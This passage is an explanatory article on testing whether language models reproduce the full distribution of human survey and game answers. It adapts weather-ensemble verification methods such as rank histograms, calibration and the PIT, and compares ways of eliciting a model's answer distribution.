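# Testing whether AI models reproduce the full distribution of human behavior, with methods from ensemble weather forecasting

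## What it means for a model to match a distribution of behavior

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible continuation. Researchers and companies now use such models as stand-ins for people, for example to answer a survey before anyone pays for real respondents, or to play one side of an economic game. Similarly, engineers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic, where a policy (a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation) controls the surrounding cars. The people these models replace differ from one another. Some players keep all the money while others split it, and some drivers brake late. A model that always gives the most common human answer matches the typical person but doesn't reproduce this variation.

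So a model that stands in well for people has to vary the way people do. Meteorologists have spent decades developing checks for this kind of property, because their forecasts also consist of many possible outcomes with different probabilities. Most of these checks can be applied to AI models with little change.

### Two distributions over the same answers

If a researcher puts one question to a language model a thousand times, the answers come out in certain proportions. A thousand people who answer the same question also produce proportions. Write $x$ for the question or situation and $y$ for an answer. Then $P_H(y \mid x)$ is the share of people who answer $y$, and $P_M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model does. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model "distributionally pluralistic" with respect to a population if it is as likely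 to give each response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the same requirement as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $g$ names the group of people that the model should reproduce. The recorded answers or actions of that group are the reference behavior.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes its questions from the game show Family Feud. On one question, 49 of 100 respondents said magazines, 43 said newspapers, 4 said road signs and 2 said billboards. A model that matches this distribution says newspapers almost as often as magazines, and occasionally says billboards.

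The human distribution is itself an estimate. With 100 respondents, a share of 49% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a model that says magazines 45% of the time is within one standard error and shouldn't be faulted for the difference. The estimate also describes only one population, and someone has to choose which. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general product like ChatGPT, but leave the question open. They also warn that a model that matches its population will repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and that randomness is undesirable where behavior needs tight control. Matching a distribution is a sensible goal for simulating people, but it would be an odd one for a model that gives dosage advice.

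### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. A majority model always outputs yes, while a matching model outputs yes at random 70% of the time and no otherwise. The majority model's output matches the answer of a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and the matching model's output does so 58% of the time.

The majority model's answer matches a person's 70% of the time. The matching model's answer matches when both are yes (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are no (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), for a total of 58%. The majority model is twelve percentage points more accurate, although only the matching model reproduces the population's split between yes and no.

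If people give answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the model gives it with probability $q(y)$, the expected agreement is $\sum_y q(y)\,p(y)$. This is an average of the $p(y)$ weighted by $q(y)$, so it is largest when the model always gives the most common answer. Any score that counts agreement with individual people therefore rewards a model for dropping the minority answers. On the Family Feud question, a model that always says "magazines" agrees with 49% of respondents, while a model that matches the distribution of their answers agrees with about 43%.

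Psychologists have long studied the same arithmetic in people. *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations* (DiBerardino and Anderson, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that an urn held 30 green and 10 red marbles and earned 50 cents for each correct guess. Always guessing green wins 75% of the time, but most participants guessed green three times in four, which wins 62.5%. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of people's answers to over 500 questions, includes a card version with seven 1s and three 2s. It treats ten guesses of "1" as the normative answer, which is right for someone paid per correct guess. But DiBerardino and Anderson point out that matching gives an experimenter more information. Someone who always guesses green shows only that they know which color is more common, while someone who guesses in a three-to-one ratio shows that they know the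 whole distribution. Similarly, the majority model's 70% accuracy doesn't show whether it has learned anything about the other 30%.

Real survey data also show that accuracy can miss a large change in how closely a model matches the human distribution. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and asked for these people's answers to ten questions. One prompt required a single answer. The other required a probability for every option, and the most probable option counted as the model's guess. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, accuracy was almost the same with the first prompt (0.587) as with the second (0.583). But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's overall distribution and the human one, which ranges from 0 (identical)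 to 1, fell from 0.090 to 0.011.

Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, and it scored 0.589, almost the same as the 0.587. On the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries, the table scored 0.388 and Haiku's single answers scored 0.170. Much of the earlier work nevertheless scored models against the majority answer. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) objects to this practice because people's answers vary substantially.

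### Many forecasts, one outcome

Weather centers used to run their model of the atmosphere once, from the best available estimate of the current weather. Palmer (2018), who helped build ensemble forecasting systems, explains in the history *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* that small errors in that estimate grow at a rate that depends on the weather itself, so forecasts that are useful on average will occasionally be badly wrong without warning. Palmer's example is the storm of October 1987 over southern England, which the forecasts missed.

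An ensemble forecast replaces a single model run with many runs, called members, each from a slightly different starting state and often with some randomness in the model. The British Met Office began using seven-run ensembles for its monthly outlook in November 1985, and Palmer believes this was the first real-time ensemble system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has produced ensembles daily since 1992. It moved to 51 members twice a day in March 2003, according to *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014).

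An ensemble forecast is hard to check because each day delivers only one outcome. If 15 of 50 members have rain and it rains, the 30% forecast was neither right nor wrong. Forecasters can instead collect many days with a 30% forecast and check that it rained on about 30% of them. More generally, the weather that occurs should look like one more member of the ensemble. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), which presents an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, describes the ideal as an ensemble whose members nobody can tell from the truth. Rank histograms check this visually by plotting how often the observation falls at each position among the sorted members, and scoring rules measure forecast quality as a number.

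The terms translate to AI models as follows.

| Weather | Simulated survey | Simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast case: one place on one day | One question, with any description of the respondent | One traffic situation |
| Member: one run of the weather model | One answer sampled from the language model | One action sampled from the policy |
| Ensemble: all runs for that case | All answers sampled for that question | All actions sampled for that situation |
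| Observation: the weather that occurred | One person's answer | What one human driver did |

The typical faults of weather ensembles also have counterparts in models of human behavior. Palmer writes that too little spread has been a problem in ensemble forecasting from the start. Price and colleagues describe a related problem, in which weather models trained to minimize squared error produce blurry maps that resemble the average of many possible weather states rather than any one of them.

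Weather and survey responses differ in how much of the true distribution researchers can observe. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes forecasting as a process in which, on occasion $t$, nature picks a true distribution $G_t$, the forecaster issues a distribution $F_t$, and the outcome $x_t$ is a single draw from $G_t$. The paper notes that $G_t$ is hypothetical in practice. A given day's weather happens only once, but a researcher can ask thousands of people the same survey question, estimate $G_t$ closely from their answers, and compare the two distributions directly. This makes some of the meteorologists' methods unnecessary for plain survey questions.

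As cases are defined more narrowly, though, the tester soon has to pool over many of them again, as a meteorologist does, because each case has only one or a few observations. A driver meets a particular arrangement of cars at particular speeds only once. A survey question may have only three real answers, or one, from respondents of a given age, region, religion and party. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that finer groups have fewer respondents.

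The spread in a weather ensemble reflects ignorance about a single outcome, whereas the spread among survey respondents is disagreement between actual people. A better model of the question will not remove that second kind of spread, but knowing more about the respondent can.

### Calibration, sharpness and the level of the match

Gneiting and colleagues distinguish calibration from sharpness. Calibration is the statistical agreement between the forecast distributions and the outcomes that occur, so judging it requires both. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, which can be measured from the forecasts alone. The majority model from the yes-or-no example is as sharp as possible but badly calibrated, since it puts 100% on an answer that 70% of people give. A model is under-dispersed if its outputs vary less than the reference behavior and over-dispersed if they vary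 more. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible *subject to* calibration, and sharpness is desirable only under that condition.

Checking calibration over all cases together can miss large differences between forecasters. In one simulation, each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, where $\mu$ is itself drawn each day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the exact distribution for that day's outcome. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. Over 10,000 simulated days, both pass the standard calibration check, because the climatological forecaster has the overall frequencies right even though it uses no information about the particular day.

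With people, the place of the day's weather is often taken by group membership. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. Overall, half prefer A. A model that answers fifty-fifty for everybody matches the overall figure. So does a model that has the groups the wrong way round, at 20% and 80%, and is off by 60 points in each. The overall distribution is an average over groups,

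$$P_H(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

with $w_g$ the share of group $g$ in the population, and in an average, errors of opposite sign cancel.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four questions from the World Values Survey, with respondents sorted into several hundred demographic groups. Across 164 combinations of model variant, question and method of obtaining the answers, the median score for closeness to each group's distribution was about 0.83 out of 1. The median score for whether the same groups differed from one another in the model as in the survey was about 0.06. Chen and colleagues found that models can also exaggerate differences. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers.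 A claim that a model matches people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the match is for the whole population, each group or each situation. Even a match within every group does not mean the model can predict what any one person will say.

### Training stages that shape the distribution

How closely a language model's distribution resembles a human one depends partly on how its developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses "post-training" to mean all the training that comes afterward. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a good response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons between responses to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people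 like. It then adjusts the language model toward responses that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

Text prediction and preference tuning have different targets. Text prediction encourages a model to learn the distribution of what its training population wrote, as Sorensen and colleagues note, but those writers are seldom the people in the survey. Preference tuning moves the model toward responses people prefer, which *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from the responses people give. Someone may like an assistant to be patient and thorough, yet answer the same question themselves with two careless lines. A model tuned toward preferred responses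 can lose much of the human variety, in the bad case through mode collapse, where its outputs concentrate on a few answers.

### The giving example

Some of the tests need a numerical example because yes-or-no answers are too coarse to show how they work. Suppose each participant in a game receives a sum of money and decides what share of it to give away. People's shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so as many people give between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6. Real players' shares cluster more than this, but an even spread keeps the arithmetic short. Two models simulate the participants. The narrow model's answers are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, and the constant model always answers 0.5.

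| | Mean share | Standard deviation | Average distance from a random person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or a model that matches them | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.333 |
| Narrow model | 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.271 |
| Constant model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

Comparing means reveals no problem with either model. Average distance, the natural counterpart of accuracy for numbers, is misleading here because it ranks the constant model first and a perfect match last, for the same reason that accuracy favored the majority model. Half of the people give less than 0.25 or more than 0.75. The narrow model never produces these amounts, and the constant model misses them by at least a quarter of the money.

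## Obtaining the model's distribution: sampling, token probabilities and stated percentages

The distributions of the narrow model and the constant model were given, but for a real language model, a researcher has to obtain $P_M(y \mid x)$. The researcher can ask the model the same question many times, ask it once for each of many simulated people, read off the probability that the model computes for every answer, or ask the model to state percentages. These elicitation methods often give quite different distributions for the same model and question, so whether a model passes a test can depend on the method.

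### Sampling one prompt many times

Sending one prompt to the model $n$ times and counting the answers is the closest counterpart of a weather ensemble. Each call starts a fresh conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. The estimate of a share $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which means that halving the error takes four times as many calls. Short answers are cheap, though. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers to each of 448 problems from about twenty models, and all its experiments together cost about 300 US dollars.

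The setting that matters most is the temperature $T$. If the model computes probability $p_i$ for token $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

instead. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Suppose a model's own distribution is 70% yes and 30% no, the same as the human one. At $T = 0.5$ it answers yes 84% of the time, at $T = 2$ it does so 60% of the time, and at $T = 0$ it always answers yes. Researchers like low temperatures because they make results repeatable, but here they turn a matching model into a majority model. Temperature also never changes the order of the answers, so it can't repair a model whose most probable answer is wrong.

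A related setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. On the Family Feud question, a model with exactly the human distribution and a top-p of 0.95 would never output billboards, because magazines, newspapers and road signs already add up to 96%. Some providers don't offer these controls. Suchecki and Florès (2026) report in *Answering the persona, not the person* that OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models accept neither a temperature nor a top-p value.

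The format of the prompt also affects the answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the General Social Survey, about 10% of answers changed for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewriting the respondent's profile as a sentence instead of a bulleted list changed about 9%. Running an identical prompt twice changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's, so arbitrary formatting choices changed more answers than sampling did. Shuffling the options on every call keeps position from consistently favoring any one option, but it also adds spread to the ensemble that is unrelated to opinions.

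### One simulated person or many

Most survey simulations put a persona, a short description of a person, at the start of the prompt. The ensemble usually consists of one answer from each persona. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey. Each listed 31 attributes, including country, age, health and the importance of 21 personal values such as following rules. Asking each persona 15 questions took 210,000 calls per model.

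An ensemble of this kind mixes two sources of variation. Write $r$ for the persona and $y$ for a numerical answer. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid r)\big].$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[y \mid r])$ is the variation between personas, measured by how much their average answers differ. The term $\mathbb{E}_r[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid r)]$ is the variation within personas, measured by how much a persona's answers vary, on average, when it gets the same question again. Sampling one persona repeatedly shows only the variation within that persona, while sampling many personas once each shows the total variation but not how much comes from each term.

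The parts matter because different populations can produce the same pooled answers. In the giving example, suppose that each persona in one simulation always gives its own fixed share, and that these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In another simulation, each persona picks a new share at random between 0 and 1 each time. The pooled answers are flat in both simulations and match the human distribution perfectly, but the personas in the second have no settled inclination to give much or little.

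*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measures how consistently simulated people answer, using the between-person share of the variance, which equals the correlation between two independent answers from the same simulated person. The human benchmark comes from one of the paper's surveys, in which most participants answered the same political questions again ten days later. Three common ways of adding variety to simulated respondents are raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding life stories. On the open model Qwen3.8-27B, all three left the personas much less consistent than people, at 33–59% of the human retest correlation. A simulated survey repeated after ten days would therefore show about twice as much change of opinion as really occurred.

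Suchecki and Florès found too little variation between repeated runs. They asked GPT-5-mini 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between runs was 12% of the variance that the 31 attributes leave unexplained among real people. The attributes accounted for 2.4 times as much answer variance in GPT-5-mini as among real people, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models playing a persona filled in questionnaires about themselves. The assigned persona explained 92% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated conversations explained about 7%.

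These results appear to conflict because the papers compare personas with different things. Bang and colleagues compare a persona with one person who answers twice, while Suchecki and Florès compare it with all the people who could share a profile, who disagree with one another. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they imply different amounts of spread in repeated answers, so a tester has to decide whether a persona represents one person or a group before calling an ensemble under-dispersed.

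It is also unclear how much personas help. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without a persona on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. Adding a persona did not clearly improve the agreement between the two small open models they tested and the real respondents. Agreement hardly changed on most questions, but it became noticeably worse on a few questions and for some small demographic groups.

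### Reading the probabilities of answer tokens

If the answer options are labeled A to D, the model computes a probability for each letter before it produces one. A researcher can read these four probabilities from a single call and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives the whole distribution without sampling error, and for one-token answers, repeated sampling at temperature 1 would converge to the same distribution. Abaskohi and colleagues compared token probabilities with samples from a small Llama model and found that they agreed closely. The samples missed the target distribution because the probabilities themselves differed from it.

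Getting the right token probabilities can be difficult. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely option may get no value. Bang and colleagues got no answer probabilities from the interface they used for GPT-6.1 Sol. Several tokens can begin the same answer, so their probabilities have to be added. A model may also start with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't show which option it chose. Researchers get around this by supplying those words themselves or by blocking every token that isn't a valid option. The total probability of the valid options before rescaling is worth checking. In the open models that Bang and colleagues used, it averaged over 99%, so this was a minor concern.

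Token probabilities also depend strongly on how the options are labeled. Ahnert and colleagues gave models each question in four versions, with the options written out or labeled with letters, and in the original or reversed order. They measured how well the four answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when they took the most probable first token and 0.74 when they made the model choose one option in a fixed format.

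Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the token probabilities for the answer depend on the steps written in that run. The model's full distribution is an average over all the steps it might have written, so estimating it takes many runs even when token probabilities are available.

### Asking for percentages

A researcher can also ask the model to state the distribution, for example as a list that assigns 25% to A and 45% to C. This takes one call and works with any model that can write text. The researcher can then use the stated percentages with an ordinary random number generator to draw as many ensemble members as needed.

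Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this method with reading token probabilities and with having the model write a sequence of 30 answers (starting, for example, ABBBA) as if drawing from a particular group's opinions. The questions came from American opinion polls, international surveys and a new survey on which books people would like to read. For each question, they described a group to the model and compared the model's distribution with the group's real one. They measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares for each answer and equals 0 for a perfect match.

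| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The raw token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options and were further from the true distribution than giving every option the same share, which scores 0.363. Raising the temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. Part of the distance for the sequences is unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues call the remaining pattern a knowledge-to-simulation gap, meaning that the models described opinion distributions better than they sampled from them. The sequences' distance was 9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 44% (Claude 3 Opus) larger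 than that of the stated percentages.

A coin experiment in the same paper does not depend on the model's knowledge of the group. The prompt gave the probability of heads for a biased coin and asked the model for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the given probabilities, but the stated percentages and the 30-flip sequences came much closer.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but stated percentages have kept their advantage in later tests. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight elicitation methods on ten open models and four political surveys, with 32 million simulated answers in all, and stated distributions consistently matched the groups' distributions best. Chen and colleagues found the same with newer models when they compared single answers with stated percentages on the General Social Survey. Besides Haiku 4.5, they tested Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and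 Llama 3.3 70B, with about 100 respondents per question. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average distance, in bits, of the model's and the human distribution from their midpoint. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, an estimate of 60% scores 0.008 and a model that always answers yes scores 0.17. The four models scored 0.011 to 0.023 with percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers.

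How the answers combine explains much of this. Suppose a model puts the chance of a yes at about 60% for every profile. If the prompt asks for a single best guess, the model answers yes every time, and the simulated population is unanimous, as it would be under the majority model. If the model states 60% each time instead, the pooled distribution is 60% yes and 40% no.

Smaller models often can't state percentages in the required format. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were unusable on the General Social Survey, and 85% on the World Values Survey, where many questions have ten options. Haiku failed 40% of the time on the World Values Survey. A stated distribution is also a guess about a group, like one a well-informed person might make. Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate the same percentages for the American questions. The workers scored 0.250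 and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues note that nobody would accept a social science survey whose results came from participants guessing other people's opinions.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, ask whether the percentages a model states are related to how it answers. They call the stated percentages the model's knowledge distribution and its token probabilities the behavior distribution. On World Values Survey questions, the two distributions had the same most probable answer only 56–68% of the time across three open models. They also differed in how evenly they spread probability across the options. On a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (all options equal), the human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87 and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

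So stated percentages are somewhat too flat, which can make a model look better than it is at predicting a population's answers. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched OLMo 3.1 32B's percentages. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents happen to spread their answers almost evenly, so nearly any flat guess fits them. Comparing results with a guess of equal shares for all options, as Meister and colleagues did, reveals such cases.

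Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the token probabilities and the stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, this average had the same most probable answer as the token probabilities in 95.6% of cases, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. But its total variation distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The average is therefore worse for reproducing human answers, though it may still be acceptable for describing the model.

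When a model's answers to survey questions don't match people's, the reason may always be that the model doesn't know what people think. UnpredictaBench avoids this ambiguity by using problems whose true distribution is known exactly. Some prompts name the distribution, for example a Poisson distribution with mean 18, while others describe a random process or show a short program and ask for one possible output. Abaskohi and colleagues compared 100 answers from the model with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of values at or below any given value. The benchmark's score, KS@100, is the percentage of problems on which the test does not reject the model's answers at $p < 0.0001$.

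That standard is lenient. By the usual large-sample formula, a model with 100 sampled answers fails only if the gap somewhere exceeds about 22 percentage points. The narrow model from the giving example has a gap of 25 points, because a quarter of the people give less than 0.25 and the model never does. It would fail with 100 answers but almost always pass with 20, where the limit is about 50 points.

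A random number generator passed every problem. Among the language models, which date from spring 2026 or earlier, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did best, passing 32.6%, while GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. With just two answers per problem, Sonnet passed 97.8%, so its individual answers were plausible and the failures appeared only when many answers were taken together. Not knowing the distribution can't be the main explanation, because GPT-5.4 passed about one in ten of the problems posed in words, even though two thirds of those problems name the distribution.

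Changing how values were elicited helped some models. Nemotron's average pass rate on the text and code problems rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to 40% at 1.2. Asking it for ten values in one reply raised the rate from 35% to 52%, presumably because the model can avoid values already in the list. The smallest Llama model did slightly worse with lists. Reasoning before the answer added at most a few percentage points. One Qwen model's reasoning covered a broad range of candidate values, but its final answer was the same number nearly every time.

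Lists are less useful for simulation than these gains suggest. Each simulated player makes one decision without seeing what the others chose, so the spread within a list doesn't carry over to their choices.

### Results that depend on the settings

Every method leaves many settings open. To test how much they matter, Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the questions came together or separately. The people's real scores on two psychological questionnaires correlated at 0.26, while the correlation in the simulated data ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version of GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, very close to the human value, but the same setup gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. How well a configuration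 reproduced the distribution of answers to one questionnaire was not significantly related to how well it reproduced the distribution for the other.

Some of this is due to chance, because the sample had only 85 people. When Cummins split the real participants at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones. The second study used 500 respondents, so its results are harder to attribute to chance. It repeated a 2023 analysis by Argyle and colleagues, who had reported that simulated Americans reproduce the associations between traits such as party, age and church attendance. Their simulated associations correlated with the real ones at 0.72. Across Cummins's configurations, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so another defensible setup could have led to a much less favorable conclusion.

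Only 53 of the 66 configurations gave enough usable output for that comparison, partly because some models refused to state a person's gender, age or race. In the first study, some configurations at temperature 0 gave identical answers for all 85 people. Researchers often drop such cases, but a refusal or a complete lack of variation is a result about the elicitation method, and leaving it out makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

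Cummins recommends fixing the criterion in advance, choosing the configuration on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. This worked poorly with 85 people, where the chosen configuration missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. With 500 people, agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Trying several elicitation methods now takes little work with *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models. It supports token probabilities, fixed-format answers, free answers that a second step classifies, and stated percentages.

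A test result therefore applies to the combination of a model and an elicitation method. On the same benchmark, Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's distance from group opinion was 0.229 when they asked for percentages and 0.550 when they read token probabilities.

For a model that acts, such as a player in an economic game, the relevant method is the one that produces its actions. An agent normally chooses by generating a single output, without using the percentages it would state if asked, so a good stated distribution is no evidence that its actions will follow that distribution. A designer can make them follow it by requesting percentages at every decision and drawing the action with a random number generator, and then the stated distribution is the right thing to test. Otherwise the ensemble has to consist of the agent's own actions, from repeated runs of the same situation with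 the prompt, temperature and reasoning settings it will have in use.

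## Rank histograms and the comparison of spread with error

Once a tester has fixed the elicitation method, the model can give any number of answers for each case, but a narrowly defined case often has only one human answer. Comparing each of a few hundred such human answers with the model's ensemble of answers for the same case can show whether the model's distributions are generally too narrow, too wide or off-center. Meteorologists make this comparison with a plot called the rank histogram and a number called the spread-error ratio.

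### Building a rank histogram

1. Take one case, such as a question put to a person with a known profile, and draw $M$ members from the model.
2. Sort the members and find where the observation falls. Its rank is 1 if it lies below all the members and $M+1$ if it lies above all of them.
3. If the observation equals one or more members, choose at random among the ranks it could take.
4. Repeat this with new members for all $N$ cases and plot the share of cases at each rank.

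Three groups of meteorologists proposed this plot independently in 1996 and 1997, according to Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*. If the model matches the reference behavior, every rank is equally likely and the plot is flat apart from chance. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, derive this from a weak assumption called exchangeability: the joint probability of the observation and the members stays the same when any of them trade places. All $(M+1)!$ orderings of the $M+1$ values are then equally likely. The observation has rank $k$ in exactly $M!$ of them, because the members can fill the other $M$ places in any order. Therefore

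$$P(\text{rank} = k) = \frac{M!}{(M+1)!} = \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

The argument still holds with ties if they are broken at random. This amounts to giving each value a random number and ordering equal values by that number, which treats the observation and the members alike.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so answers about age and income can go into the same plot. It also holds within any subset of cases, provided the tester chooses the subset using only information known before the observation, such as the person's profile. Selecting the people who gave the most money would shift the observations toward high ranks even for a perfect model.

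Drawing new members for each person matters when many people answered the same question. If a tester ranks 1,000 people against the same nine members, the plot mostly shows how those nine happen to be spaced. In the giving example, even for a model that matches human behavior, the share of people who fall between two neighboring members averages 10% across ensembles, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points.

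### Reading the shape

With nine members there are ten ranks, so a flat plot has 10% of the observations at each. The three models of giving produce these plots:

| | Rank 1 | Each of ranks 2 to 9 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow model | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Constant model | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The narrow model never gives less than 0.25 or more than 0.75, so the quarter of people who give less than 0.25 always get rank 1, and the quarter who give more than 0.75 always get rank 10. The other half are spread over the same range as the members, so they are exchangeable with the members and divide evenly among the ten ranks, with 5% of all people in each. The constant model's members all equal 0.5, so everyone falls below all of them or above all of them.

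This U shape is the usual sign of an under-dispersed model. An over-dispersed model produces a dome. For example, if the people's shares ran from 0.25 to 0.75 and the model's from 0 to 1, the two middle ranks would each hold 18% of the observations and the end ranks about 1% each. If a model's answers are too high, the histogram slopes down to the right, because most observations fall below most members.

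Moderate errors are harder to see. *Rank Histogram*, a tutorial for the Python forecast-verification package `scores`, simulates 100,000 cases with ten members each. Ten members give eleven possible ranks, so a flat histogram has 9.1% of the observations at each rank. The lowest and highest ranks each hold 14% when the members' standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.3, and 5% when it is too large by the same factor. When the members are on average 0.3 standard deviations too high, 14% of the observations fall at the lowest rank and just under 6% at the highest.

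### Ties, and models that give a whole distribution

On a five-point scale, most observations tie with at least one member, so the rule for ties strongly affects the plot. In the yes-or-no question that 70% of people answer yes, code no as 0 and yes as 1. If a tester ignores ties and counts only the members strictly below the observation, everyone who says no gets rank 1. With nine members from a perfectly matching model, the lowest rank then holds 33% of the observations instead of 10%. Breaking ties at random makes the plot flat again. The scores package divides each tied case equally among its possible ranks, which gives the same plot on average with less noise.

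The histogram still shows faults under this rule. Suppose people use all five points equally often and a model uses only 2, 3 and 4, each a third of the time. The 20% of people who answer 1 always get the lowest rank, and the 20% who answer 5 always get the highest. The remaining 60% are spread evenly over all ten ranks, so the two end ranks hold 26% each and the others hold 6% each.

With only two options, a rank histogram can't separate spread from bias, because the share of yes answers determines both the mean and the variance. For the majority model, 37% of the observations fall at the lowest rank and 7% at each of the others, which looks as if the model's predictions are simply too high. Options without a natural order, such as magazines and newspapers, can't be ranked. A reliability diagram works in both situations. It groups the cases by the probability the model gave an answer and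 plots how often people in each group gave that answer. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, caution that small ensembles tilt this diagram toward overconfidence even when the members are consistent with the truth. For example, a matching model will sometimes produce nine members without a single yes, but some of the people in those cases will still say yes.

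If the model supplies a whole distribution, as it does with stated percentages, the tester doesn't need samples. The probability integral transform (PIT) is $F(y)$, the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the observed value $y$. If $F$ is continuous and is the true distribution, then for any $p$ between 0 and 1

$$P\big(F(y) \le p\big) = P\big(y \le F^{-1}(p)\big) = F\big(F^{-1}(p)\big) = p,$$

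so the PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their histogram has the same characteristic shapes as a rank histogram. For answers on a scale, $F$ rises in jumps, and the randomized PIT fills each jump at random:

$$F(y^-) + U\,\big[F(y) - F(y^-)\big].$$

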